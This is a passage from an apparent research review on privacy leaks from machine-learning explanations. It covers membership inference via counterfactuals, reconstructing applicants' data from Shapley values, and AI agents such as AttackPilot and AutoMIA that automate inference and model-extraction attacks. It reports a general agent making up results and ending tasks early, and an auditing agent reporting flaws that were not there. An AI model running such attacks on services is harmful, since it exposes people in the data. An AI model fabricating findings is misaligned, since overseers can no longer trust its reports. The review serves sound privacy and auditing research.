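*XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) applies the distance idea to LIME as well as to counterfactuals. The target service returns a decision and an explanation but no probabilities. The attacker first calibrates the attack on records whose membership they already know, for instance from a leak or from having contributed to a shared training set, and then sends one request for each person of interest. Calibration needs no shadow models. The main tests used 300 known members and 300 known non-members, though 30 of each were nearly enough.

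The table shows the share of correct guesses on equal numbers of members and non-members. NICE finds a similar person who got a different decision and copies that person's values into the record until the decision changes. Growing Spheres searches at random in ever wider shells around the record. The Wachter method uses numerical optimisation to look for the smallest change that alters the decision.

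| Data | Gap attack, no explanation | LIME | NICE | Wachter | Growing Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 69.2% | 85.0% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
| Location | 66.1% | 71.0% | 74.0% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| Texas-100 | 65.2% | 64.0% | 62.7% | 76.3% | 82.0% |
| Adult | – | – | 50.6% | 49.1% | 49.2% |

Purchase-100 and Texas-100 come from the same sources as in the 2019 study, and Location has 446 features. The Adult model has only 14 features and is as accurate on new people as on its training data, so none of the counterfactuals revealed anything. This attack poses little risk to a company whose model resembles the Adult one, but it would badly expose the shoppers in Purchase-100.

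#### Why LIME leaked this time

Shokri and colleagues used the variance of LIME's weights, while Hamdache and colleagues used the whole simple model that LIME fits around a record, including its constant term. They calculated how far the record is from the line where that model's output is 50%.

Suppose two refused applicants receive the same LIME weights, 0.3 for income and 0.4 for savings, but LIME's simple model gives the first a 60% chance of refusal and the second a 95% chance. The older attack can't distinguish them because the variance of their weights is identical. The distance to the line is the gap between the chance of refusal and 50%, divided by the length of the weight vector, which is 0.5 for both applicants. The distance is therefore 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2 for the first applicant and 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9 for the second.

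The 60% and 95% also approximate the probabilities that the service withheld, so some of the leak may come from LIME revealing a number that many services publish anyway. If so, adding LIME to a service that already returns probabilities would expose less than these results suggest, and publishing the weights without the constant term would hide the distance. The study tested neither case. On Texas-100, LIME's 64.0% is below the gap attack's 65.2%, so there is no sign that LIME revealed anything extra.

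#### Why the direction varies

In every test on tabular data where the attack worked, members were further from their counterfactuals than non-members. In two tests on the same image classifiers, members were further away with SEDC but closer with DiVE. SEDC makes a counterfactual by blurring parts of the picture until the classifier changes its answer, while DiVE uses a generative network to produce an altered picture.

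The direction must therefore depend partly on the explanation method. DiVE's generator, like C-CHVAE's, learns to imitate the data, and Hamdache and colleagues trained it on many of the same images as the classifier. The generator may redraw images it was trained on more accurately, which would make their altered versions look closer to the originals. It would then be a second source of leakage, separate from the classifier. DiVE also revealed more than SEDC, with 84.3% of guesses correct on CIFAR-10 compared with 72.2%.

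#### When the service finds no counterfactual

Growing Spheres sometimes failed to find a counterfactual. On Texas-100 it failed for 21.6% of members but only 4.1% of non-members, presumably because members are further from the boundary and so more often beyond the search's range. With equal numbers of each, about 84% of the failures would belong to members, so an attacker could learn something about membership from an error message alone.

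NICE never failed to find a counterfactual on any dataset, but its counterfactuals still exposed training-set members on three of them. A company that fixed such failures by searching further would return some unusually distant counterfactuals, which also point to members.

### Explanations built from training records

Shokri and colleagues also studied explanations that reveal training data directly, by listing the training examples that most influenced a decision. A training record often strongly influences its own prediction, so an attacker who submits it may see it listed, which proves that it was in the training set. By sending many queries, the researchers recovered almost the whole training set for data with many features. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so members of minorities were at particular risk.

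Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues (2026), in *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy*, point out that several popular explanation methods include raw training values. One draws a line for every person in the training data, showing how that person's prediction would change with age, for example. DiCE can choose its counterfactuals from the training data, an option developers usually turn on to make the suggestions realistic. With that option on, an applicant who asks how to get a loan receives a real customer's details. All seven methods in the study were open to membership inference, and four also let an attacker extract training data.

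Counterfactuals that are not copies of training records may still resemble them closely enough to reveal who was in the data. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a collection of counterfactuals as synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate a real dataset. Existing attacks on synthetic data look for places where the artificial records cluster more tightly than the general population would. A person whose record falls in such a cluster is more likely to have been in the training data.

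The attacker has no access to the model and uses only counterfactuals that other people have received and a small sample of records from the same population. A limit on queries per customer would therefore not help. Without the counterfactuals, the attacker could only guess, so this design should measure unusually well how much the explanations themselves contribute to the attack.

On most of the data, that contribution was close to zero. The AUC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on Adult and on a newer set of US income data, and between 0.49 and 0.54 on HELOC. It was clearly higher only on COMPAS, the smallest dataset, where it ranged from 0.60 to 0.69. Babaei and colleagues also reran Pawelczyk and colleagues' distance attack. It stayed near chance except on COMPAS, where it reached 0.65 with one type of counterfactual. They did not test C-CHVAE, so the rerun doesn't contradict the earlier 0.679.

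The COMPAS figures may be too high. This version of COMPAS has only eight features, and many people in it have identical records. To ensure that no non-member was in the training data, the team excluded anyone whose record matched a training record. This removed people with common profiles from the non-members but not from the members, so an attack that only recognised common profiles would beat chance without detecting membership. This would also explain why COMPAS looked vulnerable with every type of counterfactual, including the type the team expected to be safest, which produced the highest AUC.

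One of the four types consisted entirely of real training records, which the team included as a check. Even with these records, the AUC was only 0.51 on Adult. The attack looks for statistical clusters, so it makes poor use of the fact that every record it sees came from the training set. An attacker who knew where the records came from could search the collection for a matching record. A match would be strong evidence in data with many detailed features, but on COMPAS the matching record might belong to someone else with the same eight values.

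### How much the explanation adds

The gap attack is a weak baseline, because patient attackers can measure the distance to the boundary without explanations. Choquette-Choo and colleagues did this in 2021 by repeatedly altering a record until the decision changed. Hamdache and colleagues list that attack's success rates as 87.4% on Purchase-100, 89.2% on Location and 80.3% on Texas-100, with about 10,000 requests per person. Growing Spheres explanations gave better results on Purchase-100, much worse results on Location and similar results on Texas-100. The figures come from different target models, so small differences mean little.

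On this evidence, an explanation helps an attacker mainly by replacing thousands of requests with one. With fewer than 100 requests per person, the older attack improved on the gap attack by only about four points. The service still evaluates its model many times for each explanation, but the attacker doesn't pay for those evaluations or risk detection by making them. A company that relies on query limits to protect its training data would therefore lose much of that protection by adding explanations.

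*Explanations Leak* (Oksuz et al., 2026) ran an attack with and without counterfactuals and found that the counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77% on EEG data (recordings of brain activity). This is the largest gain from explanations in a direct comparison of this kind, but it comes from one dataset.

*Please Tell Me More* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest warning against crediting explanations too readily for an attack's success. It first tests an attack on image classifiers that uses both the model's error and an explanation, trying seven explanation methods in turn. On CIFAR-100, the attack identified between 0.3% and 0.6% of training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.5% for a standard attack without explanations.

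They then used the explanations in a different attack, which alters the pixels that an explanation marks as important and measures how the classifier's confidence falls. A classifier tends to rely more heavily on the key features of images it was trained on, so its confidence in those images drops faster. With Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of a picture that mattered most, this attack identified 5.0% of members at the same false-positive rate, ten times as many as the standard attack.

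But the new attack also sends extra queries for each image. Oksuz and colleagues report that a version that divided the image into segments and altered those, without using an explanation, also improved substantially on the older attacks, so part of the tenfold gain came from the repeated queries.

### Average accuracy and the people most at risk

The first experiment by Liu and colleagues also shows how an average can exaggerate a privacy leak. Adding Grad-CAM raised the AUC to 0.84, from 0.72 for the standard attack, but the share of members caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose only from 0.5% to 0.6%. The attack became better at sorting the whole population into likely and unlikely members, but it could confidently identify hardly any more members than before.

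In one test by Pawelczyk and colleagues, on HELOC with Growing Spheres, their attack had an AUC of 0.503, which would normally count as a failure. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 3.7% of members. A company that checked only the AUC would have concluded that its explanations were safe.

Hamdache and colleagues report average success and AUC but no true-positive rates at low false-positive rates, so it is hard to tell how many people their attack could confidently identify. The 95.0% result on Purchase-100 applies when half of the candidates are members. The full dataset has 197,324 shoppers, and the target model was trained on 10,000 of them. If an attacker tested everyone and was right about 95% of each group, they would flag about 9,500 members and 9,400 non-members, so a flagged shopper would have a roughly even chance of being a member.

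Averages also hide differences between people. Oksuz and colleagues conclude from nine membership studies that outliers and hard-to-classify records repeatedly leak more than others. They describe an attack by Ma and colleagues that selects only such records. Its identifications can be mostly correct, but its success rate doesn't apply to the whole population. Such studies should therefore report how many people the attacker left out and whether a real attacker would have the information needed to choose the targets.

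The type of explanation is also a poor guide to the risk. *DeepLeak* (2026) compared 15 explanation methods and proposed ways to reduce the leakage. According to Oksuz and colleagues, an explanation's sensitivity to small changes in the input and the number of features it highlights predicted leakage better than the method's family did. Differentially private training addresses the cause more directly by limiting how much any single record can influence the model. However, it may make the model less accurate, and Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that it could also move the decision boundary and leave some applicants with advice that is harder to follow.

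## Reconstructing a person's data from their explanation report

Membership inference does not threaten someone who applies for a loan after the lender has trained its model, but the explanation they receive can still expose the data in their application. For example, a SHAP value of −4 for income can reveal the applicant's income even if the report omits it.

The caller who sends the application, the data subject it describes and the attacker can be three different parties. Someone who applies online is both caller and data subject. But a mortgage broker might send the application, and a thief might find the explanation report in the broker's files years later. Training methods that protect the people in the training data don't protect the applicant, who isn't one of them.

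Researchers have studied this leak less than the others. Only four of the 25 studies in the review by Oksuz and colleagues cover it, and the latest of those is from 2024, although the reviewers checked for new work until August 2026.

### Working back from Shapley values

Shapley values are the game-theory scores that SHAP approximates. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (Luo, Jiang and Xiao, 2022) considers reports that list these values without the applicant's details. A bank might send such reports to an outside company to check its model for bias, and customers might post them on social media. Some explanation software prints the applicant's details next to the scores, so anyone with the report can read them without an attack.

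The attacker first sends their own records to the service to collect pairs of inputs and explanations. In one version, the attacker has realistic records, as a rival bank would, and trains a model to predict the input from the explanation. In the other, the attacker has no such data and sends random records. For each feature, they find the random records whose Shapley values are closest to the victim's and average those records' inputs. If those inputs are too far apart, the attacker leaves the feature blank.

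Luo and colleagues trained models on six public datasets and tested the attacks on three explanation platforms from large technology companies. After 100 queries, the attacker with realistic records had an average error of 10% of each feature's range. The attacker without data estimated 28% to 95% of the features, depending on the model and dataset, with an average error of about 14%. In one example, sending 1,600 queries instead of 100 reduced the error by only 3 to 5 percentage points.

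A 10% error means six years for ages from 20 to 80, but £50,000 for incomes from zero to £500,000, which is too large to reveal much about an ordinary salary. The attack's error therefore has to be compared with a baseline. On the Adult data, it averaged 7.7%, compared with 19.3% for an attacker who copied the values of a random person. Always guessing each feature's median would do better than copying, but its error would still be at least half as large, or about 9.7%, so the explanations did help. The study didn't test an attacker who saw only the model's prediction, so it doesn't show how much the explanations leaked beyond that.

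#### Which features and models leak most

The attack recovered important features most accurately. On artificial data with three important features and nine irrelevant ones, the errors were 4% to 6% for the important features and 12% to 13% for the others. The pattern was less clear on hospital records of diabetic patients, where the feature most strongly related to the output had an error of 12%, about the same as some of the most weakly related features.

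Luo and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the Shapley values with the noise in them. Exact Shapley values take too long to compute when there are many features, so services usually estimate them from a sample, which adds random error. If both the values and the noise follow a normal distribution, a Shapley value reveals this many bits of information about its feature:

½ log₂(variance of the Shapley values ÷ variance of the noise)

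If the first variance is 16 times the second, the result is 2 bits, about as much as learning which income quartile an applicant is in. An unimportant feature has Shapley values close to zero for everyone, so the noise hides most of the differences between people. Adding enough noise to hide the important features too would make the explanation useless. The ordinary sampling error in the tests made little difference to the attack.

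The type of model also mattered. The table shows the share of features that the attacker without data could estimate after 100 queries. The paper calls this the success rate, but it counts every estimate, accurate or not.

| Data | Neural network | Support-vector machine | Random forest | Gradient-boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card customers | 59% | 56% | 45% | 47% |
| Diabetic patients | 39% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
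| Truck faults | 78% | 90% | 31% | 29% |
| Insurance customers | 95% | 61% | 32% | 30% |

The support-vector machine tested here draws a smooth, curved boundary, while gradient-boosted trees are a sequence of small trees that correct one another's errors. Smooth models leaked more than tree-based ones. When a model's output changes steadily with income, each income tends to have its own Shapley value, but a collection of trees can give the same value to people with different incomes.

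Preventing overfitting therefore doesn't prevent the leak. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network during training, reduces overfitting and so tends to protect training records. But it generally made this attack more accurate, because it produced a smoother model.

### Exact recovery from linear regression

Luo and colleagues later withdrew a theorem from their paper because its proof contained an error, so their argument relies mainly on experiments. *Evaluation of Feature Inference Risk from Explainable AI metrics* (Toma and Kikuchi, 2024) proves that, for linear regression, the attacker can recover the input exactly.

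The proof works because a linear model adds a separate term for each feature. Raising an applicant's income by one unit adds 2 to the lender's score, whatever their savings are, so the Shapley value for income depends only on income. If the attacker plots income against its Shapley value, all the applicants lie on one upward-sloping straight line.

The attacker doesn't need to know the weight or the average. Suppose they submit two applications of their own, with incomes of 3 and 5, and receive Shapley values of −2 and +2. The line through those points is

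income = 4 + Shapley value ÷ 2

so a stranger's report with a value of −4 reveals an income of 2. Toma and Kikuchi's proof requires more records than there are features, because their attacker fits each feature to all the Shapley values at once.

The attack can't recover a feature that the model gives no weight, because that feature's Shapley value is always zero. The proof also requires exact Shapley values. In Toma and Kikuchi's tests on the Adult data and two banking datasets, linear regression was the most exposed of five model types, but small errors remained because the software only approximates the values. The same reasoning would apply to logistic regression if the service explained the underlying score, but not if it explained the probability, which isn't linear in the features.

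Toma and Kikuchi also found that LIME leaked less than Shapley values but still allowed better estimates than random guessing. Luo and colleagues had found almost no leak from LIME, with an error of 18.8% against 19.3% for copying a random person, but acknowledged that their attack would need adapting to methods other than Shapley values. Their result may be due more to the attack than to LIME, because Toma and Kikuchi found that how the attacker trains the reconstruction model greatly affects its accuracy. A LIME report that includes "income of 3 or less" also reveals the applicant's income range without any attack.

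### Inferring race or sex

An attacker may want only one fact about a person, such as their race or sex. Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations reveal these two attributes. They trained neural networks on Adult, COMPAS, US law student, and credit card data, and explained the networks' decisions with four methods, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The attacker obtains explanations for similar records that include race and sex, then trains a classifier to predict race or sex from an explanation.

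They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of people the attack assigns to a group who really belong to it, and recall is the share of the group's members that the attack finds. A perfect attack scores 1. The table compares the attack's average scores over the four datasets with those of an earlier attack that used only predictions.

| Are race and sex among the model's inputs? | What the attacker sees | Race | Sex |
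|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Explanation | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Yes | Prediction only | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| No | Explanation | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| No | Prediction only | 0.83 | 0.79 |

When the model uses race and sex, the explanation includes a score for each, and these scores tend to differ between groups. The attack worked almost as well with only the score for the attribute being inferred.

Explanations can reveal a person's race or sex even when the developer has removed those attributes, because the remaining features can act as proxies for them. The Adult data, for example, have a column for family relationship whose entries include "husband" and "wife". A model that relies on this column will tend to produce different explanations for husbands and wives.

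Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations leak more than predictions whether or not race and sex are among the inputs, but their results clearly support this only when those attributes are included. When they are removed, the averages for explanations and predictions are about the same, although the attack's precision for sex on the Adult data was still higher with explanations (about 0.79) than with predictions (about 0.69).

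Some of the scores may also reflect little more than group sizes. If 60% of the people in a dataset belong to one group, a program that assigns everyone to that group has a precision of 0.60, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.75. On the credit card data with sex removed, the attack had a precision of about 0.60 and an F1 score of 0.72 to 0.74. Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing such attacks with assigning everyone to the larger group, and with predictions made from the proxy features alone. The second comparison matters because an attacker who has someone's application could predict their sex from it directly, so the explanation is a danger mainly when the attacker has only the report.

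Proxies explain the attack's success better than memorisation does. Several columns together can indicate someone's sex even if each is only weakly related to it. Duddu and Boutet suggest that the model memorised private information, since they found almost no correlation between race or sex and the other columns. But they tested the attack on people who were not in the model's training data, so the model can't have memorised those people's details.

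### The report as personal data

A bank that deletes an application but keeps its Shapley values may still hold the applicant's income in another form. Luo and colleagues therefore argue that the right to be forgotten, which lets people have their data erased, should extend to explanations.

Removing the applicant's name doesn't necessarily make a report anonymous. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against ML* (2025) notes that sex, job, postcode and age can together identify someone, because public sources such as electoral rolls may contain the same details alongside names. It adds that a confidential fact exposes a person only if someone can link it to them. Most of the reconstructions by Luo and colleagues were probably too rough to identify anyone, since an age that is wrong by six years leaves many candidates. A report stored under a customer's name is a more immediate risk, because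 the link already exists. With a linear model, the recovered details could be exact enough to identify the person even without a name.

Oksuz and colleagues describe a similar problem with images, a 2021 attack that reconstructs a picture from the classifier's prediction and a saliency map. Because the map preserves the picture's layout, the reconstructions were better than those made from the prediction alone, and maps for several classes improved them further. They point out that a reconstructed face can be recognisable even when many of its pixels are wrong.

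### When software agents keep or share reports

None of these studies involved AI agents, but their results suggest that agents could make the leak more common. Suppose someone asks an agent to apply to several lenders and find out how to improve the chances of approval. The agent receives an explanation with each refusal, logs it, and sends it to a budgeting service for advice. The agent is the caller, its user is the data subject, and anyone who later obtains the explanation could be the attacker. A privacy filter that removes the user's income might leave the Shapley value of −4, because it looks like a fact about the lender's model.

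An agent that serves many users could also collect the examples an attacker needs. If its log contained a hundred applications to one lender with their explanations, someone who stole the log could use them to reconstruct other customers' data from their explanation reports. The thief would not need to query the lender, so the lender would see no unusual traffic.

If the agent always stores the application next to the explanation, the explanation adds little risk, because a thief can read the application itself. The danger arises when the agent shares the explanation more widely than the application or keeps it longer. Rules on storage and access should therefore protect an explanation as carefully as the application it describes.

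## An AI agent that carries out inference attacks

Specialists designed and ran nearly all the attacks described so far. Non-specialists would struggle to run them even with the code, because each attack needs suitable data, a suitable type of model and sensible training settings. AttackPilot, which Wu and colleagues published in November 2025, makes those choices automatically. They built it for companies, auditors and regulators who want to check a machine-learning service but know little about inference attacks, which use a model's answers to work out private facts about the model or its data.

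### How AttackPilot works

The user briefly describes what the service does, such as predicting age from a photograph, and gives its address and the format of its inputs and outputs. A controller agent decides which attacks are possible and starts a separate agent for each one. Each of these agents picks a dataset and a type of model, sets the training parameters, runs the attack, and writes a plain-language report that suggests defences.

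AttackPilot can run four kinds of attack: membership inference, model extraction, data reconstruction, and attribute inference. Data reconstruction is an attempt to recreate the images the target was trained on. Attribute inference predicts a trait, such as gender, that is unrelated to the service's purpose.

Wu and colleagues tested the agent on 20 image classifiers that they had trained and hosted themselves. Eight recognised animals and vehicles, and 12 classified faces. All 20 returned a probability for each class but no explanation. The face classifiers also returned embeddings, the numbers a network computes internally on the way to its decision, and the attribute attack depends on these.

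The researchers gave the agent prepared scripts for every attack, a list of datasets and model types, and step-by-step guidelines for each decision. Each dataset had been split in half, with one half used to train targets and the other supplied to the agent, so the agent could always find a close match. An outsider attacking a company's model would rarely have such good data.

### Reliability and cost

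With the language model GPT-4o, AttackPilot completed every possible attack in all five runs on every service. A general agent for machine-learning experiments, also using GPT-4o and given the same scripts and data, did so in 26.3% of its runs. Sometimes it ended the task just after saying it would prepare the attacks. It also made up results when it had none, and tried to use a dataset of animals and vehicles to learn to infer facial traits.

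Wu and colleagues then added AttackPilot's main features to the general agent one at a time. The completion rate rose to 78.0% when each attack had its own agent, to 64.9% with actions designed for these attacks, and to 50.5% with a running record of important details, such as file locations. Much of AttackPilot's reliability therefore came from the researchers' design rather than from GPT-4o.

The agent's success also depended on its language model. Mixtral and Llama 3.1, two open models from 2024, tended to get stuck, and a single repeated action made up 89% of Mixtral's steps. The newer o3-mini succeeded on all 20 services and DeepSeek-V3 on 18. All these models are far behind the best ones available in late 2026, so agents can probably now complete the steps of a supplied attack without serious difficulty.

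An average run took 17 minutes. The $0.63 cost covers only the language model's fees, not the computing power needed to train models or the service's query charges, if any. AttackPilot makes expertise cheap but doesn't lower those charges. At $1 per thousand requests, for example, 3,000 requests would cost $3, nearly five times as much as the agent.

Wu and colleagues also tested model extraction with a limit of 3,000 queries. They gave AttackPilot an extra tool that ranks images by how useful they are to the attack. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the tool raised the copied model's accuracy from 34.8% to 42.0%. On the other four datasets, it added 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points. The limit still seems to have protected the CelebA models, because every copy made without the limit was at least 51.8% accurate.

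### Comparison with a human expert

The table compares AttackPilot with a human expert who used ML-Doctor, an existing toolkit for the same kinds of attack. Each figure is an average over the services to which the attack applied.

| Attack | Measure | AttackPilot | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Correct guesses | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| Model extraction | Accuracy of the copy | 52.0% | 49.2% |
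| Attribute inference | Correct guesses | 72.4% | 74.8% |
| Data reconstruction | Average error (lower is better) | 0.0520 | 0.0513 |

The extraction comparison favoured the agent because the expert kept ML-Doctor's default settings, which gave the copy the same architecture and training settings as the target. AttackPilot followed the researchers' guidelines and tended to use more powerful networks, more data and longer training. The gap was widest for a small, simple network trained on CelebA, where the agent's copy was 51.8% accurate and the expert's 35.3%. Without that target, the agent's average lead would fall from 2.8 points to 2.1. Wu and colleagues say that the expert didn't adjust the settings for each target because this would have taken a lot of work. An expert who did so might well have beaten the agent.

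In membership inference, the defaults favoured the expert, who knew how the researchers had trained each target and could train shadow models in the same way. AttackPilot came within one point of the expert without that knowledge, which is more impressive than its lead in extraction. But the targets were easy to attack, because each had trained on at most 5,000 images for 300 passes, which encourages overfitting. The study also measured average accuracy, which Carlini and colleagues showed can hide whether an attack identifies any member of the training set with confidence.

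The study included no non-experts, so it doesn't show that they could use AttackPilot or understand its reports. It also gives little evidence that the agent could go beyond the methods it was given. In a side experiment, Wu and colleagues supplied a script for a different attack, which alters images so that a classifier mislabels them. AttackPilot tuned the script well enough to reduce the target's accuracy to below 10% on four of the five datasets. When it tried to turn the script into a more advanced attack, it introduced many bugs and failed.

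### Agents that devise their own methods

Agents in later studies depended less on supplied methods. Two research teams independently built systems called AutoMIA, in which agents invent new membership attacks. *Automated Membership Inference Attacks (AutoMIA)* (Tran, Kotevska and Xiong, 2026) describes agents that propose an attack in ordinary language, write the code, test it and record the result, with later proposals building on earlier successes and failures. Each search was limited to 100 designs and two hours.

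In one test, the agents tried to identify which scientific papers were in the training data of Pythia 1.4B, a small language model. Their best attack had an AUC of 0.730, compared with 0.547 for a method designed by people. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected only 8.0% of the papers in the training data, up from 6.0% for the human-designed method. The gain at that rate was larger for another language model, OPT 7B, from 2.0% to 9.2%. The system did about equally well on language models without a human-designed attack to start from.

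Tran and colleagues also attacked models that process both images and text, and reached an AUC of 0.770 on a set of Flickr photographs. However, they report that a classifier reached 0.944 on the same photographs without using the target model at all, because the members and non-members came from visibly different collections. The 0.770 is therefore weak evidence that the agents detected anything the model had memorised.

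The other system, described in *AutoMIA* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also attacks models that handle images and text. It needs the model's raw score for each possible next word, and its developers note that such access suits internal audits. Its improvement over the best existing method varied widely. In tests on passages of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), it raised the AUC from 0.616 to 0.778 on one model, but only from 0.993 to 0.994 on another.

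The strongest evidence that an agent can copy a model without being given an attack method comes from *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026). Liu and Yang tested GPT-6 Astra on 32 models that predicted death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. For each model, GPT-6 Astra had a tool that ran the code it wrote and returned the model's predictions. It knew what each fact meant and what type of model it was querying, but it had no patient records. It was asked to explain each model, list its problems and write a formula that imitated it.

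A run took a median of 16 minutes. On patients whom the models had not seen in training, the agent's formulas accounted for an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 95.9% for a formula that an analyst fitted using the training patients' data. This comparison also favours the agent, because its formulas had a median of 128 terms and the analyst's had 42. The study does not show how few queries are enough. GPT-6 Astra used the tool about 12 times per run, but it could ask about many invented patients each time.

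### The missing test on explanation interfaces

The claim that AI agents can exploit explanations at scale combines two separate findings. Specialists have used explanations to attack models, and agents have attacked services that return predictions or internal representations. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public study in which an agent attacks a classifier through its explanations.

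The review by Oksuz and colleagues covers work up to August 2026, and none of its 25 studies used an AI agent as the attacker. The newer membership attack by Hamdache and colleagues follows a fixed procedure. Research on the security of AI agents also tends not to address agents that carry out inference attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers 116 papers but deliberately excludes attacks on ordinary image and tabular classifiers.

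The closest test, another experiment by Tran and colleagues, targeted a language model that returns its reasoning trace, the working it writes before its final answer. The agents searched the traces and answers for signs of membership. Compared with the best human-designed method, their attacks raised the AUC from 0.777 to 0.827 on scientific papers and from 0.799 to 0.843 on books. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of members detected rose from 7.7% to 12.9% on the papers and from 8.2% to 18.5% on the books.

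But the human-designed method also used the reasoning traces, so these gains reflect the agents' skill and don't measure what the traces leaked. The agents also designed only the calculation that turns a response into a membership score, not the questions put to the model. A reasoning trace is free text from a language model, which is quite different from a counterfactual or a list of feature scores.

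Agents could probably run many of the published attacks on explanations, although this has not been tested directly. Most of these attacks are fixed procedures, and AttackPilot could already run supplied scripts using a model from 2024. It is much less certain that explanations would help a capable agent. The Autolycus attack worked as well without LIME's explanations as with them, and GPT-6 Astra made close copies from predictions alone. Agents might therefore make attacks more common but less dependent on explanations. Explanations would matter more where a service strictly limits queries, since one explanation can replace many ordinary queries.

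Oksuz and colleagues propose a benchmark that could help settle this. It would offer the same model through several interfaces, such as one that returns only decisions, one that adds scores and one that adds counterfactuals, and would give the attacker the same background knowledge each time. They also criticise tests of defences that assume the attacker never adapts. An agent would be a useful attacker for the benchmark because it could switch methods when the service withholds counterfactuals, as a determined human attacker would.

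### Auditors and attackers

AttackPilot needs only an ordinary customer's access, so an attacker could use it as easily as an auditor. Wu and colleagues attacked only their own services and planned to review each applicant before granting access to the tool.

That restriction would have withheld something valuable when GPT-4o was a leading model, because a general agent usually failed without AttackPilot's special actions and guidelines. The restriction probably achieves less now. Tran and colleagues have published their code, although they acknowledge that it could help adversaries find stronger attacks on deployed models. Liu and Yang needed little more than a general-purpose language model and a tool for running calculations.

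Auditors still have some advantages over outside attackers. Both AutoMIA systems improve their attacks by testing them on records whose membership is already known. A company has a list of its training records, while an outsider has to find some. The company can also give its auditor unlimited queries and access to internal scores.

An auditor with access to the model can also check the agent's conclusions and discard its errors. Liu and Yang's results suggest that this is necessary. They planted a flaw in 24 of their 32 medical models, and GPT-6 Astra found it in 69 of 72 runs. But it also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that the researchers could check failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, though 15% of all checkable reports described something that was not in the model. An outsider without that access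 may have no way of telling which of an agent's findings are true.

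## Language models' reasoning and self-explanations

The explanations in the attacks on classifiers came from software that analysed the target model or ran it on altered inputs. A language model can instead write its own explanation. For example, a lender that used one to assess applications could ask it after each refusal what the applicant would have needed to change. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer.

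### Testing counterfactuals that a model writes itself

Researchers normally cannot check such an explanation against a language model's whole decision boundary, because there are too many possible inputs. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using very small sets of inputs. In one task, a model used a person's age and level of education to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers asked for a prediction on all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. Two similar tasks, on house prices and heart disease, had four features each.

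They then asked the model to change each input so that it would have given the opposite answer, and submitted the result in a fresh conversation, where the model could not see its earlier prediction. A counterfactual is valid if the answer changes. It is minimal if no closer input would have changed the answer. When a valid counterfactual changed the input more than necessary, the researchers measured the excess distance as a fraction of the greatest distance between any two inputs.

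They tested seven language models, including OpenAI's o3, with two kinds of request.

| Result | Any counterfactual | Smallest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Valid on the income task, average of all models | 97% | 36% |
| Exactly minimal, average of all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Excess distance for o3: income, houses, heart disease | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

When the models were free to suggest any change, they usually suggested much larger changes than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 described the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. When the models were asked for the smallest change, most of their suggestions were too small to change the answer. No model found the exact minimum more than 32% of the time on any task.

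Rewording the request and measuring distance in other ways made little difference. An unstable boundary didn't cause the failures. When the team put the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 different wordings, its predictions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the counterfactuals that had originally failed did so under all 50 wordings. Poor arithmetic can't explain the stronger models' failures either, since o3 correctly picked the closest of four inputs in all 1,000 trials of a separate test.

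Mayne and colleagues suspect that the models don't try to predict their own answers. In the 30 samples they read of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning about house prices, the model often discussed the boundary of some other model and never considered whether the altered house would change its own prediction. Instructions to make that prediction raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Standard training rewards accurate knowledge of the world, but not predicting what the model would say in a separate conversation.

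All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But real decisions involve many more than four features, which makes the smallest change harder to find.

### Why these counterfactuals reveal little about the boundary

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that makes the same decisions. The refused applicant at (2, 1) reads in the model's explanation that (10, 10) would have been enough. This is true, but (10, 10) scores 30 when the threshold is 10, so the applicant might save for years unnecessarily. The explanation is also of little use to an attacker, because (10, 10) is so far from the boundary.

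If the lender asks for the smallest change, the model might output (2.5, 1). That point scores only 6, so an applicant who followed the advice would be refused again. An attacker who trusted the advice would train a surrogate to approve someone the lender refuses.

The attacker can check the suggestion by submitting it as a new application, but this takes another request and returns an ordinary decision, which the attacker could have obtained without an explanation. The explanation therefore probably leaks little additional information. This is an inference from Mayne and colleagues' results, since they did not try to copy any of the models. The applicant is worse off than the attacker, because a person may need months to raise their income and find out that the advice was wrong.

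The findings on classifiers should carry over better to language models when a service uses an algorithm to search for counterfactuals and checks each one against the model, because the caller then receives an input known to change the model's answer. How the service produces the explanation matters more here than whether the target is a language model.

### Reported campaigns to copy language models

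A company that copies a general-purpose language model usually wants its abilities, not its mistakes, so it cares more about accuracy than fidelity and doesn't need to locate a decision boundary. The usual method is distillation, and written reasoning is valuable for this because it gives the student model both the teacher's answer and the steps that led to it.

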